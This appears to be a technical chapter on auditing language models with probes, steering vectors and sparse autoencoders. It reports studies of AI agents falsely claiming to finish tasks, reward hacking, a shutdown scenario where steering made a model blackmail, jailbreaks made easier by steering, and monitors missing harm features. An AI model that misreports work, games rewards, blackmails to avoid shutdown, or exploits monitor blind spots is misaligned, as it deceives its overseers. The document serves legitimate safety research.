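A linear probe trained on 4,096-dimensional activations has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can nearly always fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a representation of honesty, and even accuracy on new data can come from memorised details.

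Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 as a check on probes of grammar. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it may be learning the task itself rather than finding something the model represents. To check a probe for lies, a researcher could give every question a random label and test the probe on new answers to the same questions.

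Al Zami and colleagues ran a related check, comparing their directions with 1,000 random ones. On the knowledge denials in Llama-3.3-70B, one random direction in 40 reached an AUROC of 0.926 or more. Without this comparison, an auditor could report an AUROC of 0.9 on that dataset without knowing that chance could easily produce it.

Random directions can do so well because the two groups of replies differ in an obvious way unrelated to belief. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, whereas only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. A text-only baseline that checks whether a reply denies knowledge gets an AUROC of 0.916. This difference may also explain why other probes could be so badly wrong on this dataset, since any probe that scores denials as honest will rank most of the lies as honest.

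Differences in wording can also make a probe look more general than it is. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) transferred perfectly to the other two. But every lie came from a prompt that opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A search for the word "fiction" could therefore have separated the lies from the honest answers just as well. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

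A stricter test holds the words constant. Al Zami and colleagues selected the replies that consisted only of "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They also built a direction from the same denial written after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer. This direction reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, higher than nearly all random directions. It only narrowly beat random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma. This is some of the best evidence that activations can distinguish a lie from an identical honest statement. The lies and honest replies still followed different questions, so the direction might partly reflect the kind of question asked.

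### Counting directions by removing them

Researchers can also ask how many directions carry the information. They train a probe, rescale its weights to a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, and remove that direction from every recorded activation:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a linear probe, remove its direction from the model's activations, and train a new probe on what is left, repeating until accuracy falls to chance. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to models' arguments for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and after nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion.

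A single unit for deception can also survive several rounds of probing and removal, so this result is weaker evidence against a discrete unit than it looks. Suppose the concept lies along one direction, and each probe's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with whatever remains of it. Removing the first probe's direction leaves a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. A second removal leaves 0.36, and after five rounds about 0.08 remains. Noise in the training data can therefore inflate the number of rounds the concept survives.

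The later probes may also rely on cues that merely accompany deception, such as a more insistent tone in arguments for wrong answers. Nearly 100 rounds show that the information is redundant in those texts, which matters to anyone hoping to erase it, but they don't show that the model has 100 concepts of deception. A low count would be more informative, because if removing one direction reduced new probes to guessing, that direction would carry all the linearly readable information in that dataset. Even then, the test changes only recorded activations, so it can't show what the model would do without the direction.

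### What AUROC hides

An auditor who monitors a model in use has to choose a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. If 2% of honest replies score higher than every lie and the rest score lower than every lie, the AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest replies misses every lie.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning purchases and clearing out email. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A probe for such false reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 5% of neutral turns, the probe caught all 37 falsifying runs, but it caught only 21 at 2% and 7 at 1%.

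The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a run of 16 neutral turns would trigger at least one about 15% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{16}$). Zhang and colleagues also replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead of those of the model that wrote the false reports. Their result shows that a model's activations can help to recognise a false report in a transcript, but it doesn't test whether a probe can detect lying from the activations of the model that is lying.

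The knowledge denials are a more extreme case. Al Zami and colleagues report that a standard probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but flagged none of the 139 lies at the threshold set on ordinary replies. The scores of both groups had shifted together, which preserved their ranking but made the threshold useless.

A lie detector's alarms are less reliable when the misbehaviour it looks for is rare, but some misbehaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open-weight models and three benchmarks. In reward hacking, a model gets its reward through a shortcut, such as copying a memorised solution. If a detector catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 95% of its alarms are correct at a 50% rate of misbehaviour, compared with about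 15% at the 1% rate in the earlier sycophancy example.

Goodfire built a direction by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The internet texts that activated it most included a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests and one about an image-conversion program that hid information for itself. Neither looks like the training data, so the direction seems to represent something general about gaming a measure. Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. Reward hacking is easier to label than lying, because researchers can often identify it from what the model did, without establishing what it believed.

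### Many concepts or poor training data

When a probe trained to detect one kind of lie fails on another, the model may have no general concept of lying, or it may have one that the probe's training data did not isolate.

The clearest evidence of poor data comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who tested eight earlier probes on texts where truth did not coincide with other properties. In one test, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC for truth was 0.17, so it was largely tracking whether the answer followed the instruction. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5, and the exception generally ranked false texts above true ones.

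They then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples with instructions to give the wrong answer. It scored perfectly on their tests for obedience and other confounders, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data for those tests. Its performance on role-play is more convincing. When true and false replies both followed the same role-play instruction, it scored 0.976, compared with 0.438 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe. Better examples greatly improved the results without any change to the model or the basic method. Other confounders probably remain, since another probe scored almost perfectly on all three confounder tests in Gemma 4 but only 0.171 on role-play.

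Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that a useful direction can be present in the training data even when the probe misses it. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play deception and tested them on other kinds. For reports that concealed insider trading, AUROC was 0.706. They then split the training activations into principal components and searched for a small set that would let a probe trained on the same role-play examples transfer. With 8 to 15 components, depending on the kind of deception, the new probes nearly matched probes trained on that kind directly, and AUROC for the insider trading reports rose to 0.929.

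The search used labelled examples from the target, which an auditor looking for an unknown kind of lie would not have. Asking a language model to pick components whose descriptions sounded general recovered much of the gain for insider trading (0.881) but little for deliberate underperformance, which rose from 0.606 to 0.662. The three selected sets had 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five components appeared in more than one set, so the kinds of deception may differ in the model as well as in the data.

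Natarajan and colleagues argue directly that there are many kinds of deception. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 specialised probes, such as "bluff" and "concealment", for each dataset gave 0.797. Some of that gain comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results. Their experiments on synthetic data are a fairer test because they knew the type of deception in advance, and the matched probes still often beat the standard one. But each specialised probe also has its own instructions, so a matched probe might do better because of shared wording or setting rather than because it detects a separate concept.

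Training one probe on every kind of lie would not settle the question. If four kinds lay along four unrelated directions, a probe could add them up and detect all four, much as a probe can detect "red" in a network that represents only red squares and red circles. A better test trains on several kinds and holds one out. Suppose each kind of lie shifts the activation by a shared direction $\mathbf{s}$ plus a direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ of its own, all orthogonal and of length one. A probe built from the average difference over $k$ kinds points along $\mathbf{s} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathbf{e}_i$. Its reading on a kind it has never seen is

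$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/k}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{k+1}}$$

This rises from 0.71 when the training data includes one kind to 0.95 when it includes nine. Without a shared direction, it stays at zero regardless of the number of kinds.

Al Zami and colleagues' results on Llama fit the shared direction better. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while training on all the others together gave 0.850, or 0.915 without the knowledge denials. Moustafa and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but their mixture came from a single source, which could have left the same confounders in place. A convincing test would vary the wording, instructions and setting within each kind of lie, so that the kinds have only lying in common.

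If two kinds of lie were unrelated in the model, a probe trained on one should perform at chance on the other, with an AUROC near 0.5. An inverted score of 0.13 requires something that accompanies lies in the training data and honest replies in the test. Suppose the training lies shift the activation by $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{c}$ and the test lies shift it by $\mathbf{s} - 2\mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are orthogonal unit vectors and $\mathbf{c}$ represents disobeying instructions. A probe along $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{c}$ then gives $(1 - 2)/\sqrt{2} = -0.71$ on the test lies, even though both kinds share $\mathbf{s}$. Inversion is therefore better evidence of a confounder than of separate concepts, although two separate concepts with opposed directions could also produce it.

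Even a probe that passed the held-out test might be detecting a shared by-product of lying. To find out whether the model uses a general concept, researchers would have to suppress the shared direction while the model runs and see whether several kinds of lying change together. A change in only one kind would favour separate mechanisms, while no change would be ambiguous because of the redundancy Pandey found in large models.

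## Steering vectors and the concept of sycophancy

A probe only reads activations, so researchers steer a model along a direction to find out whether that direction affects what the model does. Sycophancy is a common target, but auditors can easily misread the results because a vector that makes a model less sycophantic may also make it disagree with users who are right.

### How to compute and apply a steering vector

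Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use the standard recipe, contrastive activation addition. It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other doesn't. For sycophancy, a user might say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and ask whether the assistant agrees, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with each letter appended, and records the residual stream at the letter. The steering vector is the mean activation with the trait minus the mean without it:

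$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}$$

This method contrasts the model's answers. Pandey's sycophancy direction comes from the same kind of subtraction, but it contrasts users who are wrong with users who are right.

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at a chosen layer, usually at every token:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

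A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards sycophancy, and a negative one pushes it away. Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the average activation without sycophancy onto the average activation with it. The later layers then process the changed activation as usual. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal once the researcher stops adding the vector.

Researchers find a suitable $\alpha$ by trial, and a value that is too large garbles the output. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards following the developer's instructions when the user's contradicted them. One setting seemed to raise compliance from 13% to 28%, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops that happened to pass the automatic check.

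### What a change in behaviour proves

If adding a vector makes a model agree less often with users who are wrong, something in that vector affects the behaviour. A probe can't establish this, but the steering result still doesn't show that whether the model agrees normally depends on that direction.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) compared a standard sycophancy vector with vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which other researchers had extracted without using any data about sycophancy. The test gave the model a philosophical question along with the user's opinion, and measured how much more probable the user's answer was than the alternative. On average, the three role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the standard vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Yet they were nearly orthogonal to the standard vector,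 with absolute cosines below 0.17. Since very different directions can reduce sycophancy, the fact that a vector does so doesn't show that it is the model's representation of sycophancy. The paper leaves open the possibility that the vectors act through the same mechanism in later layers.

Some of the effect may not depend on the vector's direction. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length as the role vectors also reduced sycophancy on average, and the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better. In Gemma, random vectors had almost no effect, and the role vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations better. Without this comparison, an auditor would have been too confident in the Qwen result.

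A stricter test of use stays within the range of activations that the model produces by itself. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe a form of steering that sets the reading along a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ to a target $T$:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + (T - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

An auditor could take $T$ from conversations in which the model corrected the user and apply it in conversations in which the model gave in. If the model then stopped giving in, its behaviour there would depend on the reading. If it still gave in, other components might be performing the same function, as in Pandey's large models.

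### Why reading and steering favour different directions

The best direction for reading a concept is generally different from the best one for changing it, even in simple cases, so the weights of a trained probe are generally not the best vector for steering.

Let $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the difference between the mean activations with and without the trait, and let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, which records how activations vary among replies of the same kind. Reading along a direction $\mathbf{w}$ separates the two kinds of reply by

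$$s(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}}$$

standard deviations. To maximise this, substitute $\mathbf{u} = \Sigma^{1/2}\mathbf{w}$. The separation becomes the dot product of $\mathbf{u}$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$, divided by the length of $\mathbf{u}$, so it is largest when the two vectors point the same way. That gives the linear discriminant:

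$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

The discriminant gives little weight to directions in which replies vary a lot for reasons other than the trait, because readings along those directions are noisy. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so that noise is no reason to give those directions less weight. If the model responds to the whole shift that accompanies the trait, the natural vector to add is $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$.

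Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries, with variances 4 and 0.25, and sycophancy raises both by 1 on average. The mean difference is $(1, 1)$ and the discriminant is $(1/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)$. The cosine between them is 0.75, so they are about 41 degrees apart. Sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies are $\sqrt{0.25 + 4} = 2.06$ standard deviations apart along the discriminant, but only $2/\sqrt{4.25} = 0.97$ apart along the mean difference. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.93 for the discriminant and 0.75 for the mean difference.

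Suppose the average activation without sycophancy is $(0, 0)$, and an auditor pushes it along the discriminant until the probe gives the reading typical of sycophantic replies. The activation moves to about $(0.07, 1.06)$. The probe's reading is the same there as at the true sycophantic average of $(1, 1)$, but the first entry has hardly changed. If later layers respond to the sum of the two entries, the push has only 56% of the effect of adding $(1, 1)$.

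The conclusion depends on that condition. If later layers read only the second entry, a push along the discriminant would work better than an equally long push along the mean difference. We know from the algebra that the two directions differ, but we need experiments to find out which one a model responds to.

### Testing the gap in real models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

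$$\mathbf{w}_{\lambda} \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a large one gives the mean difference. In the example above, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance, 2.125, reduces the angle to the mean difference from 41 degrees to 24, and ten times that value reduces it to 5. Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effects, which they measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences. Otherwise, a direction could appear to steer better only because it disturbed the model more.

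The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probing worked best with $\lambda$ near the average variance, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. Repeating the comparison at ten depths gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was.

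Whether a probe steered worse than the mean difference depended on the concept. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. Most of that advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering test used the same texts, so it may have come from using different texts for each.

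These results come from directions computed by formula, and training a probe may give a different direction. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker also measured how much steering changed the relative likelihood of true and false answers, but a shift in likelihood doesn't always change the answer the model gives. They did not test sycophancy.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested conflicts between developer and user instructions, such as a developer requiring JSON, a data format, when the user asked for plain text. Steering with a discriminant, the direction that best separated the two outcomes at the steered layer, raised compliance with the developer only from 13.2% to 15.6%. They then trained a separate probe on each of four conflicts. Steering with the average of the four probe directions raised compliance to 53.0%, and none of the four worked nearly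 as well alone. Averaging may have cancelled what was specific to each conflict, such as the features of JSON.

That experiment shows that good separation doesn't guarantee good steering. It doesn't show that the mean difference steers best, because the most successful vector was an average of probes and the comparison did not include the plain mean difference. It also covers only one model and four conflicts about format and style, and following a user's formatting request is very different from flattering the user.

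### Steering against sycophancy and against the truth

The usual test of a sycophancy vector has users state doubtful opinions and counts how often the model agrees, so a model that disagreed with everything would pass. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore tests both sides of each topic in separate conversations.

If a model agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it is following the user. If it agrees with only one of these claims, its answer may reflect a stable opinion. Buchan's model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite claim about as often, which suggests a stable opinion rather than sycophancy. On factual topics, the statement that the Earth is flat tests whether the model accepts falsehoods, while the statement that it is round tests whether steering has made the model less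 likely to agree with true statements.

Buchan tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its weights compressed to four bits each, on 25 topics. Each prompt told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation, stated an opinion and asked for a yes or no. Buchan counted seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. The steering vector was the mean layer-8 activation before disagreement minus the mean before agreement. Buchan added it at twice its original length.

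Steering cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also cut agreement with true statements by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. (Buchan gives this second figure as 20% in another summary.) After steering, the model agreed less often with users who said that people landed on the Moon, that the Earth is round or that vaccines don't cause autism. An auditor using the usual test would have seen only the first result and reported that steering had almost eliminated sycophancy.

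So the vector was not specific to sycophancy, though it reduced some kinds of agreement more than others. The starting rates were so similar that the difference can't come from one kind of agreement having more room to fall. For each topic, Buchan used the lower of the two agreement rates to measure how sycophantic the model was. This measure predicted the effect of steering with a correlation of 0.88, and of 0.84 on 12 new topics.

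Buchan notes that this measure may instead capture how shallow the model's agreement is. Sadeghi and Becker found something consistent with this when they steered models towards "I don't know". Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that varied when they repeated the question, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that the model kept giving. A general push towards disagreement might likewise change weakly held answers about cats and leave most of the firmly held answers about the Earth intact. If so, the gap between 89% and 14% would be due more to how firmly the model holds each answer than to the vector.

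Kelkar and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on Qwen 3 32B. The model responded correctly to all eight true claims and all eight false ones when steered with the standard sycophancy vector, the Skeptic vector or the Judge vector. But eight true claims are too few to rule out an effect like Buchan's. If steering stopped the model from agreeing with any given true claim 14% of the time, the model would still agree with all eight about 30% of the time ($0.86^8$).

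### Whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement

Buchan's model seems to represent sycophantic and factual agreement differently. Buchan compared the main directions of variation among layer-8 activations before each kind of agreement. The two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.15, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical), against an average of 0.32 when Buchan divided the same activations at random. Yet the steering vector projected almost equally onto both sets, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable from activations without being "writable" through them.

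The way Buchan built the vector may be enough to explain this. Suppose sycophantic agreement shifts the activation by $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ and agreement with a true statement shifts it by $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is common to all agreement and the three vectors are orthogonal and of length one. Contrasting an equal mixture of both kinds with disagreement gives

$$\mathbf{g} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{s} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{f}$$

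Its dot product with either pattern is 1.5, so subtracting it weakens both equally. Contrasting sycophantic agreement with an equal mixture of true agreement and disagreement gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{f}$$

The dot product with the sycophantic pattern is still 1.5, but with the true pattern it is 0. The same activations can therefore produce a vector specific to sycophancy if the training examples separate the two kinds of agreement.

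Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built separate mean-difference vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They defined sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim when the model gives the right answer to a neutral question. In Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model accept false claims but hardly changed genuine agreement or praise. Subtracting the genuine-agreement vector reduced agreement with true claims and had little effect on the other two behaviours. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

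This is good evidence that Buchan's result is not a general limit on steering. The layer may matter too. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine about 0.99) and nearly orthogonal by layer 25 (0.07). Buchan steered at layer 8, where the distinction may not yet have been clear, but steering at layer 24 had almost no effect on that model. The studies also defined sycophancy differently, since Buchan's sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues used arithmetic and simple facts. Their main experiment also began with a model that almost never accepted false claims, so it shows that steering can add sycophancy selectively. Removing it selectively may be harder.

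Buchan suggests two other explanations. The distinction might lie in a few attention heads whose signals become diluted in the residual stream. If so, steering those heads should work better. Or it might emerge only as the model writes its reply, with each word affecting the next, in which case steering heads at a single layer should fail too. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* chooses heads by probe accuracy, which is a reasonable way to start, though accurate probes can steer poorly.

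The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the vector. When Buchan removed the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. In that neutral setting, the vector at half its previous strength cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a cut of only 3% in the casual setting. The vector did the most damage where there was little sycophancy to remove, which an auditor would miss by testing it only in conversations that bring out the trait.

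These results all come from one small, compressed model and one way of computing the vector. Buchan tried the same method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, but steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which was too little to test whether the effect was specific.

### Inputs on which steering fails

An average effect can also hide large differences between inputs. Earlier studies found that steering vectors that work on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), looks for the causes in 36 datasets of assistant behaviour, using Llama 2-7B-Chat.

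Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions. Suppose, for example, that the trait shifts the activation by $(1, 0)$ in three quarters of the pairs and by $(-1, 0)$ in the rest. The average is $(0.5, 0)$, which points in the right direction for most inputs but the wrong one for the rest. Sycophancy may have a milder form of this problem, because Pandey found nearly orthogonal directions for factual correctness and opinion agreement. A vector that averages two orthogonal directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, and a vector trained only on facts might have no effect on flattery about politics.

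Steering was also more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun compared different behaviours, each along its own mean difference, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same concept, so the two results are compatible. An auditor can make both of Braun's measurements before steering, because they come from the training activations. Braun also found that different styles of training prompt produced clearly different vectors that worked about equally well, another sign that a vector can work without being the only one that does or the one the model uses. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly, for which adding one fixed vector is too simple.

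*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports more consistent success, with steering reducing sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested. The reduction was usually larger where sycophancy had been more common (correlation 0.75), which is partly to be expected because high rates have more room to fall. These rates are for whole configurations, so steering could still have increased sycophancy on individual inputs.

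### Side effects on refusal

Steering one trait can also weaken a model's defences against harmful requests. Li and colleagues added vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness to six models and measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

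They traced this to a "refusal direction", the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. The sycophancy vector points partly against this direction, so making a model more sycophantic generally also made it easier to jailbreak. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in its effect on one type of jailbreak. The smallest model showed no relationship. Vectors that point along the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. Buchan raises the possibility that the model in the two-stance study rejected true statements partly because steering had activated its refusal mechanism.

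Li and colleagues then removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this typically reduced the vectors' effect on jailbreaks by only 15% to 25%. The refusal direction therefore seems to account for only a small part of this side effect, even though it predicts it very well. This may be because refusal involves several directions or because later layers restore what the researchers removed.

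In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) did better by searching for the direction to remove. Their method adjusts a single direction until the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as often as the original. Two constraints largely preserve the intended effect of steering and prevent new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded. The steering vectors were for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness.

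| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The side effect can therefore be largely separated from the intended effect, at least for these traits. In Qwen2.5-7B, the repaired vector made the model safer than it was without steering, because the method rewards additional refusals of harmful requests. This makes the method more useful for deploying a vector than for an audit, since a vector that also strengthens refusal no longer isolates the trait under study.

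### Features that look alike but steer differently

Auditors can also steer with the features that dictionary learning produces, but it is difficult to choose which one to use. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues described two features that respond to the colour green and were both active when a Claude model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

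The two features had different effects because they feed into different later features. The effective one connects to features for colour names, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. Suppressing this second feature did change the model's answer to a different question. When the researchers asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

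In a small, preliminary test, Goel and colleagues examined whether such connections help predict which feature will steer. They assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when the downstream connections were added, a modest improvement.

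The researchers also applied the idea to a safety evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it faces shutdown and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. When the researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, only one made the model resort to blackmail. That feature's connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing desperation. An auditor who had steered with one of the others could have concluded that desperation plays no part in the behaviour.

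Even when steering a feature changes behaviour, it is worth steering in both directions. If a feature represents cheating and the model uses it, strengthening it should increase cheating and removing it should not. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a forum study of one 2-billion-parameter model, both interventions raised cheating by about 25 percentage points, which suggests that both disrupted the model's reasoning. The study is weak evidence because the AI judges that counted the cheating often disagreed and the forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written work. However, the check takes little effort and applies to any steering result.

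## Dictionary learning and the concept of harm

Probes and steering vectors require the auditor to name a concept and collect examples of it first. Dictionary learning needs only the model's activations, so it could in principle reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for. That would be particularly useful when auditing how a model treats harm, because no set of tests covers every kind of harm.

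### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{a}$ into a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximate copy of the activation:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

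Each feature $i$ has its own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The list is usually much longer than the activation, so there are countless ways to copy an activation exactly, most of them meaningless. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, which favours using few features at low strengths. Some newer designs instead penalise the number of active features or keep only the strongest $k$. All of them depend on only a few concepts being active at once, which is also what makes superposition workable.

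Training produces directions without names, so researchers have to label them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual procedure in a 2025 report. A language model reads passages that activate a feature to various degrees, along with some that don't activate it, and writes a label describing the feature. It then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature activates on new passages. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

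A good average interpretability score can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most features stand for particular pairs of words and are easy to label, while a few unintelligible features do nearly all the reconstruction. Weighting each feature's score by how often it is active reveals this problem. They also note that weak activations often don't seem to fit any clear description. An auditor who sees a feature labeled "requests for weapons" knows what its strongest examples have in common, but not what a weak activation means.

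### The promise of a full inventory

If a dictionary contained every concept the model uses, correctly labelled, an auditor could read through the entries related to harm and find one such as "hiding damage from an overseer" without having built a probe for it. If no entry in the dictionary looked dangerous, the auditor could conclude that the model had no dangerous concepts. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, calls plans that depend on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model "enumerative safety", and thinks that many people were excited about SAEs as a step towards it.

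An auditor needs only one dictionary entry with the right label to find a danger, but needs a complete dictionary to rule one out. There are several reasons to doubt that any current dictionary is complete.

### How a harm feature can go missing

The sparsity penalty can itself remove a concept from some of the places where it belongs. Suppose a model represents harmful requests along $(1, 0)$ and weapon-building along $(0, 1)$. Requests to build weapons are always harmful in the training text, so they produce $(1, 1)$, while requests for help with fraud produce $(1, 0)$. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both activations exactly:

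| Dictionary | Features active on a weapons request | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| Harm $(1, 0)$ and weapon-building $(0, 1)$ | Both, at strength 1 | 2 |
| Harm $(1, 0)$ and harmful weapon-building $(0.71, 0.71)$ | Only the weapons feature, at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty is lower for the second dictionary, so training tends towards it. Its harm feature responds to fraud but not to weapons, because the weapons feature already represents the harm in those cases. Researchers call this feature absorption. An auditor who labelled the harm feature from its strongest examples would not notice the gap, and a monitor that relied on the feature would miss every request for a weapon.

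With a larger dictionary, the general feature may disappear through feature splitting. If weapons, fraud, stalking and poison each get an entry that includes harm, every request needs only one active feature, and a separate entry for harm would only add to the penalty. The model in this example has a direction for harm, but its dictionary could look the same as the earlier model's, which had only the four narrower concepts. The auditor can't tell from the list of features which kind of model it came from.

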